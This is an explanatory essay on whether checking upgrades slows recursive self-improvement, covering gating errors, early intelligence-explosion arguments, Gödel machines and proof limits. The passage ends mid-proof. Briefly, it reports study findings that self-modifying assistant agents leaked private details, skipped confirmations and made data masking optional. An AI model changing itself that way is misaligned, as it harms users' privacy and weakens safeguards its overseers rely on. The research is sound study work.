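# Does the need to check that upgrades work slow recursive self-improvement?

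## Self-improvement, takeoff speed and the question of whether an upgrade works

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an improved AI system is better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a loop would end in an "intelligence explosion", and people have argued since then about takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI would move from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long each one takes, including the time spent checking whether it worked. An AI that rewrites part of itself may come out worse, and reading the change often won't reveal this, so a person or an AI has to test the new version, which takes time and computing power. If testing takes a lot of either, or takes more with every round, the loop runs slower than a simple picture of compounding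 gains implies.

Some writers define recursive self-improvement more strictly than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, which the company said it had not achieved. Pu, Gao and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also require the system to revise how it makes its revisions. A looser definition is enough here, because the question of checking upgrades arises whether or not a person approves each change.

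### What an AI system can change about itself

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers first gather and clean a huge amount of data, much of it from the internet. Then they pre-train the model, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts that data well. Next, they fine-tune it with smaller rounds of training on chosen examples or scored tasks, so that it follows instructions and writes working code instead of just predicting text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these stages often overlap in practice, and pre-training generally needs large amounts of both computing power and data.

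Ordinary software surrounds the weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this software the harness. It includes the standing instructions (prompts), the tools the model can call, its stored memory, and the code that determines when it should stop. The survey calls a model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers once without them.

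Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes, or helps to make, to any part of itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) sort such changes by their target: the model, its memory, its tools, or the workflow that connects them. The most extensive change is to train a successor with entirely new weights.

The check required depends heavily on which of these has changed. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested code. The agent can add a line to its own prompt telling it to run tests first, and a batch of unseen coding tasks will show whether the line helps. If it instead changes the rule that picks examples for its next round of training, the change can't be tested until a trial training run has finished. If it changes the procedure it uses to revise such rules, the trial has to cover whole cycles of improvement.

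Most published evidence comes from constrained versions of recursive self-improvement. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard while a person audits the results. The most advanced work happens inside AI companies, and outsiders can see only what the companies publish.

### One turn of the loop

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set AI agents to work on the code that trains a language model. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agents ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. In each experiment, an agent proposed an edit to the training script, trained a model with the edited script for no more than five minutes, and checked the result against a single measure of error. If the error had gone down, the agent adopted the edit and started the next experiment from there;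 otherwise it discarded the edit.

The proposed new version is the candidate, the version now in use is the incumbent, and the procedure for choosing between them is the gate. A gate can be a single comparison of two scores, as it was for Karpathy, or a month of trials and a committee review. Pu and colleagues divide the cycle slightly differently, with a separate first stage for diagnosing what is wrong, but they also put an evaluation between the proposal and its adoption.

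The loop becomes recursive when the adopted version is better at one of the loop's steps. Karpathy's loop was not recursive in this sense, because the model being trained did not help propose the next edit. It does show how quickly the cycle can repeat when a check takes five minutes.

### More capable, or merely faithful?

An inspector can check whether a candidate upgrade still pursues the same aims as the current system and whether it is more capable. It may pass one check and fail the other.

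In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a family of small grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The model solved all 19 without notes. The researchers then had it keep a written memory of lessons and rewrite it after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available throughout. By the tenth pass, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to about 53%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote its lessons in one pass over the whole set, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

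A larger repeat used 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least once in ten attempts without memory. After ten passes of rewriting its memory, the model failed 13 of them on all ten attempts. The weights and the task had stayed the same, so there is little reason to think its aims had changed, but it had lost skills. Several published memory designs have no step that would reveal such a loss, because they update after every interaction and assume that no update does harm.

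*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse case. In its tests, assistant agents had access to a fictional person's email, calendar, health and financial records. The agents could edit their own instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, then did later tasks with editing switched off. Across 720 tests, self-modification raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. The modified agents also broke safety requirements in 43.9% of the tests, for instance by disclosing private details or skipping a confirmation. One agent wrote itself a tool in which hiding sensitive information was optional rather than the default.

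The unmodified agents had no safety failures on those tests. However, the researchers had searched for tests on which the unmodified agent behaved safely and the modified one did not, so the contrast overstates the effect. Over all the attempts their search generated, the failure rates were 32% for the modified agents and 24% for the unmodified ones.

The assistants would have passed a test of task completion, and the puzzle-solver would have passed a test of aims. Competence risk is the chance that a self-modification makes a system less capable, regardless of the effect on the system's goals. Whether goals survive self-modification is a separate subject with its own literature, and this section covers only competence risk.

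### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) defines a system's ability as its expected score over all the tasks it might face. An upgrade works if Δ, the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's, is above zero. A gate can only estimate Δ from scores on a finite sample of tasks, so the measured difference may be higher or lower than Δ by chance.

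A gate makes a false acceptance when it adopts a candidate whose Δ is zero or negative, and a false rejection when it discards a candidate whose Δ is positive. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls a gate reliable if it never makes a false acceptance and non-conservative if it never makes a false rejection.

Both errors slow the loop. Suppose a fraction *p* of candidates are real improvements, each worth a gain *g*, and every other candidate would cost a loss *l*. The gate lets through a share *b* of the good candidates and a share *a* of the bad ones. Average progress per unit of time is then

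$$\frac{p\,b\,g-(1-p)\,a\,l}{t_{\text{build}}+t_{\text{check}}}$$

where the bottom line is the time it takes to build and check one candidate. False rejections lower *b* and waste the effort that went into a good candidate. False acceptances raise *a* and lose ground. With a fixed amount of testing, a stricter gate trades one error for the other. More testing can reduce both, but it lengthens the check.

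Whether a loose or strict gate works better depends on how many candidates are good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good candidate adds two points and a bad one subtracts one. A loose gate passes 70% of good candidates and 35% of bad ones, while a strict gate passes 20% and 1%. When half of all candidates are good, the loose gate gains an average of about 0.53 points a turn and the strict gate 0.20. When only a fifth are good, the loose gate gains nothing on average, while the strict gate still gains 0.07.

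The formula leaves out another harm of a false acceptance. The worse version becomes the new baseline, so the next candidate can pass the gate merely by recovering the lost performance. In a recursive loop, the worse version also generates the next candidates.

Gao and colleagues compared real gates of both kinds. They let agents built on two language models edit their own harnesses for 30 rounds. The tasks were question answering, reading comprehension and programming, and each combination of model and task was run five times. A greedy gate adopted any candidate that scored higher on the validation tasks. On average, 45.59% of the candidates it adopted were no better when scored on 300 separate tasks. At their worst, the agents using this gate scored about five percentage points below an earlier peak.

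Two much stricter gates limited the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. One adopted no candidates, and the other adopted three across all its runs. In most settings, the agents using these gates finished exactly where they had started.

The gate that the researchers designed limits the share of adoptions that are bad, rather than the chance of making any bad adoption. It cut that share to 2.78% and had the highest average gain, at 24.84 points. The greedy gate came close despite its error rate, averaging about 23.6 points over the six combinations and finishing first in two of them. The greedy gate had let through between 38% and 60% of the real improvements, compared with 11% to 21% for the more careful gate.

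So in these short runs, rejecting good upgrades could slow progress as much as adopting bad ones, probably because large improvements were still easy to find. The greedy gate did fall behind where bad adoptions were most common, at 65%, gaining 7.9 points against 11.6.

### The dispute over the cost of checking

One side holds that checking upgrades takes more and more work as a system improves. As the system grows more complex, a change to one part can disturb more of the others, so there is more to test. As the easy gains run out, the remaining ones are smaller and harder to tell from noise.

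*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, is a practitioner's version of this view. Lambert accepts that AI now does real work in building AI, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at lowering a single measure of error, but building a leading general model means improving many measures together. Lambert places over 90% of the challenge of doing post-training (the training that follows pre-training) well in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse elsewhere. Checking is only one of the frictions in the essay, along with limited human supervision and competition for computing budgets, so a reader could accept Lambert's forecast and still think checking matters little.

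*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares 22 domains and reports that the strength of the available checks predicts where self-improvement occurs. Once this is accounted for, the AI's ability in a domain adds no significant predictive information. The paper also proposes, as a law, that a loop confined to one kind of component is stopped by accumulating cost before it reaches the limit of its ability. A correlation across 22 domains is weak evidence for a law, and it bears more on where self-improvement is possible than on how fast it goes.

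Others argue that tests take little time and compute relative to the gains, and take less as AI improves. One example is Karpathy's five-minute experiments. Another is an exercise that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases, in which the model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but a 52-fold speed-up is large enough to detect without a sensitive statistical test.

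AI can also do some of the checking. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and in a retrospective analysis it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses computing power. But the company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, because people cannot read code as fast as the models write it.

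The two sides disagree largely because they have different kinds of upgrade in mind. Improvements to a short training run, scored by a single measure of error, are about as easy to check as upgrades get. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement is strongest where formal or automatic checks exist and weakest where a system has to judge itself. The disagreement is then about whether the typical next upgrade will resemble a faster training script or the last percentage point of general ability. In the second case, to prevent a slowdown, better AI would have to reduce the effort of testing faster than shrinking gains increase it.

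## How the early intelligence explosion arguments treated testing

People argued about an intelligence explosion for decades before anyone could run even one cycle of self-improvement, so the early texts contain no measurements of how much time or effort it takes to check an upgrade. Most early writers assumed that a designer able to make a better machine could also tell that it was better. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky came closest to debating whether that is true.

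### Good: designing a better machine and recognizing one

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines to argue for the explosion. In steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
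4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good left the first half of step 4 implicit. Somebody has to build the second machine and find out whether it is better before it can design a third. "Could design" means that the machine is able to produce a better design. It might also produce nine worse ones and have no way to identify the better one except by building all ten.

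A defender of Good can answer that testing is an intellectual activity too, so the machine is by definition better at it than any person. This answers the worry that the machine would be unable to check its work, but it leaves open how long the checking takes. A brilliant experimenter runs fewer and better experiments but still has to wait for the results. The definition also compares the machine with people, while the explosion depends on how well the machine can judge one more capable than itself, a task that gets harder as the machine doing the judging improves.

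Good did expect the first machine to require experiment. Its designers would find the right settings by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment", and the experiments needed for a proper theory would be "laborious and expensive". The machine would then need an education much like a child's, through positive and negative reinforcement, so its makers could hardly judge a design as soon as they switched it on. Good also warned that the machine should not learn too quickly. Each artificial connection should have only a small probability of changing when the machine uses it, because otherwise the connections would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

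All of this concerns the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and Good declined to guess how.

### Chalmers: the best system a designer can make

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. Each AIₙ creates a significantly more intelligent AIₙ₊₁, and if the chain goes on long enough, it reaches AI++.

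Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this assumption, which keeps the chain going, the proportionality thesis. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the best system that AI₁ can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its creator could design. Chalmers considers the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

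The formal version shows where testing drops out. Chalmers lets *G* stand for some ability that feeds on itself, such as programming, and defines a designer's capacity to create systems with that ability as

$$G'(x)=\text{the highest } G \text{ of any system that } x \text{ can create.}$$

Because *G′* is a maximum, a designer who produces one excellent successor and ninety-nine poor ones has the same *G′* as a designer who produces the excellent one every time. The two would improve at very different rates unless the first could quickly find the good successor. Chalmers then stipulates that a system will use its capacities unless something prevents it. The chain therefore always moves to the best available successor, and the argument leaves out the time and effort needed to find it.

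One could read "capacity to create" more strictly, to cover only what a designer can produce reliably. The formal argument still holds on this reading, but the proportionality thesis becomes harder to believe because it now requires the ability to recognize good designs to grow as fast as the ability to produce them.

Chalmers lists the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen, and sorts them into three kinds:

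- *Structural obstacles.* Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, humans may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles.* The ability that feeds on itself may not bring other important abilities along with it.
- *Manifestation obstacles.* A disaster, a lack of resources, a lack of motivation or active prevention may stop systems from using the capacities they have.

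Chalmers does not list checking upgrades as an obstacle, but it could be part of several that he does list. A shortage of computing power for tests would count as a lack of resources. If each round needed more testing than the last, the effect would look like diminishing returns. Chalmers illustrates those with a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the compounded gain would never exceed about 21%. The correlation obstacle is close to competence risk. A gate that measures only programming ability would let through a candidate that programs better and does everything else worse.

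Chalmers replies to the structural worries mainly with examples. Small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, as with Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He also argues that a designer doesn't have to improve a system in small steps, because it can identify a promising but very different design and move straight to it. This helps the designer avoid getting stuck, but it makes checking more important, because the designer has to judge the new design correctly before building it, without a close relative to compare it with.

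Chalmers's argument about timing relies mostly on faster hardware. Suppose a machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The successor also needs two subjective years, but they take only one calendar year, and the next generation needs six months. If this continued, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, though Chalmers grants that physical limits would prevent this.

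If each generation also needs a one-month trial that faster thinking cannot shorten, intelligence no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. By the tenth generation, the design work takes about a day and a half, but the trial still takes a month. The system then gains a little under 10% a month and roughly triples its intelligence every year, which most people would still call an explosion. A check of fixed length limits how often the system can improve itself, but it matters much less than a check that gets longer. If the trial is itself a computation that runs on the faster hardware, it gets shorter as the hardware improves, and the limit disappears.

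### Yudkowsky: insight in place of trials

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff in blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected them in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a local jump in capability, in which one AI project would leave everyone else behind over weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

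Yudkowsky's framework does include testing. In it, the speed of progress depends on how many good opportunities lie nearby, the resources available for exploring them, and how efficiently the system uses those resources. Yudkowsky counts trials among the resources, along with computing power and sensory bandwidth. Trials also have a substitute in what Yudkowsky calls insight, which is knowledge about the structure of a problem that lets a designer skip most of the search. For example, someone who knows calculus doesn't have to solve a range of physics problems by hand.

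In Yudkowsky's example of recursion, an AI is told to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, and X happens to be the algorithm the AI itself uses. If it finds an improvement, it can rewrite its own code to use "X+1", and it then has a better memory for every later problem, including finding the next improvement. Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which gives exponential growth, instead of spending it, which gives a steady income. He didn't think equations for this kind of growth could describe a real self-improving AI, and used them only to show why past trends might not continue.

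Calling a new version "X+1" assumes that it has already been tested and found better. One reader asked at the time what "better" would mean, since a new algorithm might store memories well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for, and could judge any change by how much it helped the tasks that depend on memory. Another reader predicted that an AI modifying its own tangled code would produce many more copies that failed than copies that worked. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with insight into its own algorithms would find changes by reasoning rather than by random testing. He conceded that a badly written AI might lack this insight, and would then gain much less from improving itself.

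That concession applies to much of current AI. Nobody can read the billions of weights in a language model and work out what a change to them will do, and neither can the model. The agents in Karpathy's loop had short, readable code to work with, and they still ran 700 experiments to find out what worked. So far, AI has made trials cheaper and faster but not unnecessary. Future systems may understand themselves much better, and Yudkowsky's argument was always about more sophisticated systems than the ones that existed. But his argument holds only if systems gain that understanding before or during the takeoff.

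Yudkowsky also argued that self-improvement is unlikely to settle into a steady pace and should either die out or accelerate sharply. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form that machines can run) can optimize itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, modified some of its own rules of thumb, used the better rules to make a few further changes, and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky described the dividing line with a number from nuclear physics, *k*, which is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron sets off in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies away at a *k* of 0.9994 and grows at 1.0006.

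On this view, losses from testing change the outcome only if they push *k* from above 1 to below it. Suppose imperfect tests reject two of every thousand improvements that would have led to others. That would lower a *k* of 1.0006 to about 0.9986 and stall the loop, but it would barely change a *k* of 1.5. Yudkowsky expected *k* for AI to end up far from 1, so a small loss from testing would rarely matter, though a loss that grew with every round could.

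### Omohundro: why a system would be careful

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would take care over changes to its own software, because they affect everything it does afterwards. A good change benefits the system for its whole future, and a bad one could leave it unable to reach its goals. A rational system would therefore look hard for good changes, and if it lacked an accurate model of itself, it would try to build one first.

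Omohundro was writing about motives, but a system that studies itself before each change also spends time and computing power doing so. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, is an extreme case. Chalmers mentions in a note that it faces large practical obstacles. Omohundro's argument also assumes a system rational enough to see the danger, but the memory-rewriting model that Zhang and colleagues tested kept revising its notes while its accuracy fell by almost half.

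### Hanson: many small insights, and cities

Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools help to improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and offered Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet these tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. In the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and dispersed.

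Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs not only a few key ideas but also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate among a large community of people who build and use such tools. Hanson does not say that anyone tests these insights one by one. But a community of users does a lot of informal testing by keeping what works and dropping what doesn't, and a small team or a lone AI would have to replace that testing. In another post, Hanson observed that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do. If so, a redesign can remove something important that nobody knew was there.

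Hanson came back to the subject in a 2010 post about cities, which contains the most direct statement about checking in any of these texts. He argues that a good city depends mostly on getting a great many details right, so he doesn't believe in a "city-ularity", in which some very clever people discover a deep theory of how cities work, use it to design a perfect city, and grow rich enough to take over the world. Building a new city from scratch might make changes cheaper, but only if the builders are "damn sure" they know "which changes are actually good ideas". Hanson says minds are also vast structures of interdependent parts, so they too improve best by gradual steps.

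This analogy has a weak point as evidence about AI, because a developer can copy an AI, change the copy, watch what happens for a week and keep the old version if the new one fails, which nobody can do with New York. Copying means that mistakes do much less damage, but it doesn't make them easy to find if the parts of a mind depend on each other as closely as Hanson thinks.

In 2014 Hanson reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. His objection was about scale, so someone could accept it and still think upgrades are easy to check.

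### Bostrom: is testing recalcitrance or effort?

Bostrom, a philosopher, compressed the question of speed into one equation. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter of the book, gives it as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. In Bostrom's terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

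Bostrom judged recalcitrance by looking at different routes to higher intelligence. He expected it to be high where people have already taken the easy gains, as in public health and diet. He also expected it to be high for organizations, because the world puts huge effort into running them better and becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. He saw several reasons to expect low recalcitrance for AI. Researchers might be missing only one last insight, a system that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, and a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. He expected the effort put into improving the system to climb after crossover, his term for the point when the system itself does most of that work. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

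The reading group's contributors doubted some of the reasons for low recalcitrance. One argued that a project would probably have used the internet and spare hardware on its way to human-level AI, so these were unlikely to still be unused when it got there.

The notes don't list testing among the sources of recalcitrance. The closest they come is a remark that growth through genetic enhancement can't outpace the time people take to mature. That limit is partly a testing delay, because nobody can be sure that a genetic change has raised adult intelligence until people who have it grow up.

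Testing can be counted in the fraction as either lower optimization power or higher recalcitrance. If a fifth of all effort goes into checking, either optimization power is 20% lower than it looked or recalcitrance is 25% higher. Progress slows to 80% of its former rate either way, so the choice makes no substantive difference, but it does matter whether the share of effort that goes into checking stays at a fifth.

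An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A system starts out supplying 100 units of effort a month, and each upgrade raises both its capability and the effort it supplies by 10%. Designing an upgrade always takes 100 units, and checking the first one takes 25. In one version the check stays at 25 units, and in the other it grows by 21% with each upgrade, about twice as fast as the system's capability.

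| Upgrades so far | Ability (start = 1) | Months for the next upgrade, constant check | Months for the next upgrade, growing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.19 | 1.83 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 0.07 | 4.42 |

With a constant check, the loop keeps getting faster, and an unlimited number of upgrades would fit into about 14 months. Without any check they would fit into 11, so the constant check adds only about three months. With a growing check, the loop speeds up slightly until about the seventh upgrade and then keeps slowing down. By the thirtieth upgrade, testing takes up nearly 99% of the effort. Someone who watched only the first seven upgrades would see the loop accelerating in both cases.

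The reading group's notes reconstruct Bostrom's argument in ten steps, including the claim that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. That step fails if checking upgrades takes more and more work as the system improves. The writer of the notes thought the most controversial step was instead that rapid progress before crossover would lead either to explosive growth or quickly to crossover.

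Bostrom's equation doesn't account for delays that effort can't shorten. With enough optimization power, the equation allows any rate of improvement. But a trial that has to run for a month takes a month, however much intelligence is available. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection, recorded in the notes, that faster thinking won't speed things up very much because slower processes will soon limit progress.

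### The quantities nobody estimated

Turning any of these arguments into a forecast requires knowing how many trials an upgrade takes and how that number changes as the system improves. Yudkowsky listed trials as a resource and insight as a way to need fewer of them, but did not say how many trials a given amount of insight would save. Hanson said that a builder must be sure which changes are good, but not how sure, or what finding out would require. None of these arguments includes an estimate of what fraction of a capable system's ideas for improving itself would work, although a system that is right nine times in ten needs far less testing than one that is right once in a hundred.

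The early arguments also lacked an agreed measure of intelligence, which a test would need to compare an upgrade with the previous version. Chalmers admitted that the argument for an explosion succeeds on some measures and fails on others, such as a logarithmic one, and suggested using specific abilities like programming instead. A contributor to the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked whether a computer is twice as smart if it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or whether the measure should be how many days farther ahead it can predict the weather. Another contributor thought the chapter was too qualitative to show that AI would behave differently from any other technology.

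In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed the intelligence explosion as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a system gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. The last section calls this an open problem. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to estimate those returns, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) still describes the time each cycle of self-improvement takes as a neglected parameter. A cycle can't take less time than the shortest check the system's designers are willing to trust.

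## What a proof or a test of an upgrade can guarantee

The strictest check a system could apply to an upgrade is a mathematical proof that the upgrade helps. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a self-improving system around such proofs, partly in the hope of saving testing time. Some behaviors show their value only over a machine's whole lifetime, so a machine that tested one would have no time left to use the result. A proof could predict the result, and checking a finished proof is quick.

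### How a Gödel machine decides

A Gödel machine runs two programs in parallel, one that interacts with its environment and one that searches for proofs. The starting software contains axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code itself, what the designers know about the environment, and the resources each computation uses. Another axiom defines the machine's utility, usually its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

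The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a proposed rewrite and a proof about it. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof establishes that

$$u(\text{switch now})>u(\text{keep running the current code}),$$

where *u* is expected utility. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

This condition requires more than a local improvement. If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting, taking into account how the rewrite affects all later rewrites.

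The proof searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a valid rule to earlier lines, or recording an observation of the machine's own state. This removes competence risk in the sense that the machine never wrongly accepts a rewrite, provided its axioms are true. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine can make a harmful rewrite on the basis of a valid proof. A rewrite can also raise the machine's utility while reducing its ability. In Schmidhuber's example, a task rewards a machine for repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then score higher by deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher.

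Some useful proofs are short. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine only has to show that the time saved over its lifetime exceeds the time needed to install the change. Longer proofs are a problem because the searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With 50 possible instructions, a ten-instruction program finishes only after the search has run for roughly 10¹⁷ times the program's own running time. The machine may eventually find a better searcher, but it has to find the first one with the searcher it started with. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms to shorten the search.

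A proof-based system also has trouble trusting its successor. Before modifying itself, an agent would want to know that everything its new version proves will be true, but it can't establish this even for its present reasoning (*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, 2013). The obstacle is Löb's theorem, by which a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022). A system that trusted itself about everything could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) tried giving an agent an axiom that lets it trust future versions that use the same proof system, but found that the agent could use the axiom to justify terrible decisions. Under certain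 assumptions about the outside world, their agents could still justify minor changes that left most of the design intact.

### Why learned systems are hard to prove things about

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that the main difficulty is getting an accurate model of a complex learning system and then proving something useful about it. Uncertainty is less of a problem, since axioms can describe probabilities. They replace the proof with a statistical test that limits the chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, and their coding agents rely on benchmark scores instead. For example, even an extra tool for running tests can confuse an agent if the tool was designed for a different setup.

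Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the difficulty on a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind language models. They trained 151 versions of it to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and average accuracy was 99.92%. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. By working out how the model finds the largest number, the researchers wrote a proof that takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer. But this shorter proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.31%, and proofs of about 2²¹ operations guarantee 70% or less. A short proof has to assume the worst about any part of the model that nobody has explained, and these worst cases compound from one component to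 the next.

Such loose guarantees are of little use in deciding whether to accept an upgrade, because that requires comparing two systems. Suppose the current system is right 97% of the time and the new one 99.9%. A proof that the new system is right more than 95% of the time can't show that it is better, but a test on a thousand random inputs almost certainly would.

Automated tools can prove some facts about larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for networks with up to 138 million weights. The benchmark for image-recognizing transformers used models with fewer than 80,000 weights, which its designers had deliberately kept shallow and narrow. The tools had to prove that an image keeps its label when every pixel changes by at most 1/255. A network can pass this test and still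 be inaccurate, and the two transformers labeled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), tools that check the actual rounded calculations reach their limit at 64 to 512 neurons.

Proof has gone further with ordinary software, though it used to take enormous effort. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. A self-improving system that needed that much work to verify every change would improve very slowly.

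AI has been reducing the work needed to produce formal proofs. Donaldson saw a sudden, large improvement in models' ability to write them in late 2025. A model proposes a proof and a conventional program checks it, so the model's mistakes waste time but can't get a false proof accepted. There is growing evidence that models can also repair proofs after the code changes. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a tool in two months that placed second out of 13 in the 2026 verification competition.

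Making proofs easier to produce helps only when someone can state exactly what to prove. Donaldson's current project aims to verify the software that runs language models. The goal there is clear because the model's weights and the preceding text determine the calculation, and a faster program must carry out the same one. Nobody has a comparable specification for writing better code or giving better advice. A proof checker can't detect a bad definition of "better", so it would accept a worse system that satisfied the definition.

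### No gate is right about every upgrade

Most gates use something other than proof, such as a set of tests or an AI reviewer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* asks whether any automatic gate could always be right. Let *J(p)* be the true score of program *p*. Let *V(p, q)* be the gate's verdict on replacing *p* with *q*, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. The gate must always finish and give a verdict. It is sound if it never makes a false acceptance, and complete if it never makes a false rejection:

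$$\text{Sound: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p)$$

$$\text{Complete: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1$$

A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but the paper proves that no automatic gate is both sound and complete for all programs. The proof gives a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise.

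1. Take an incumbent *p* that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate *q* that begins by running the gate on the question of whether *q* should replace *p*. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0. It is then no better than *p*, and the gate has made a false acceptance.
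4. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1. It is then better than *p*, and the gate has made a false rejection.

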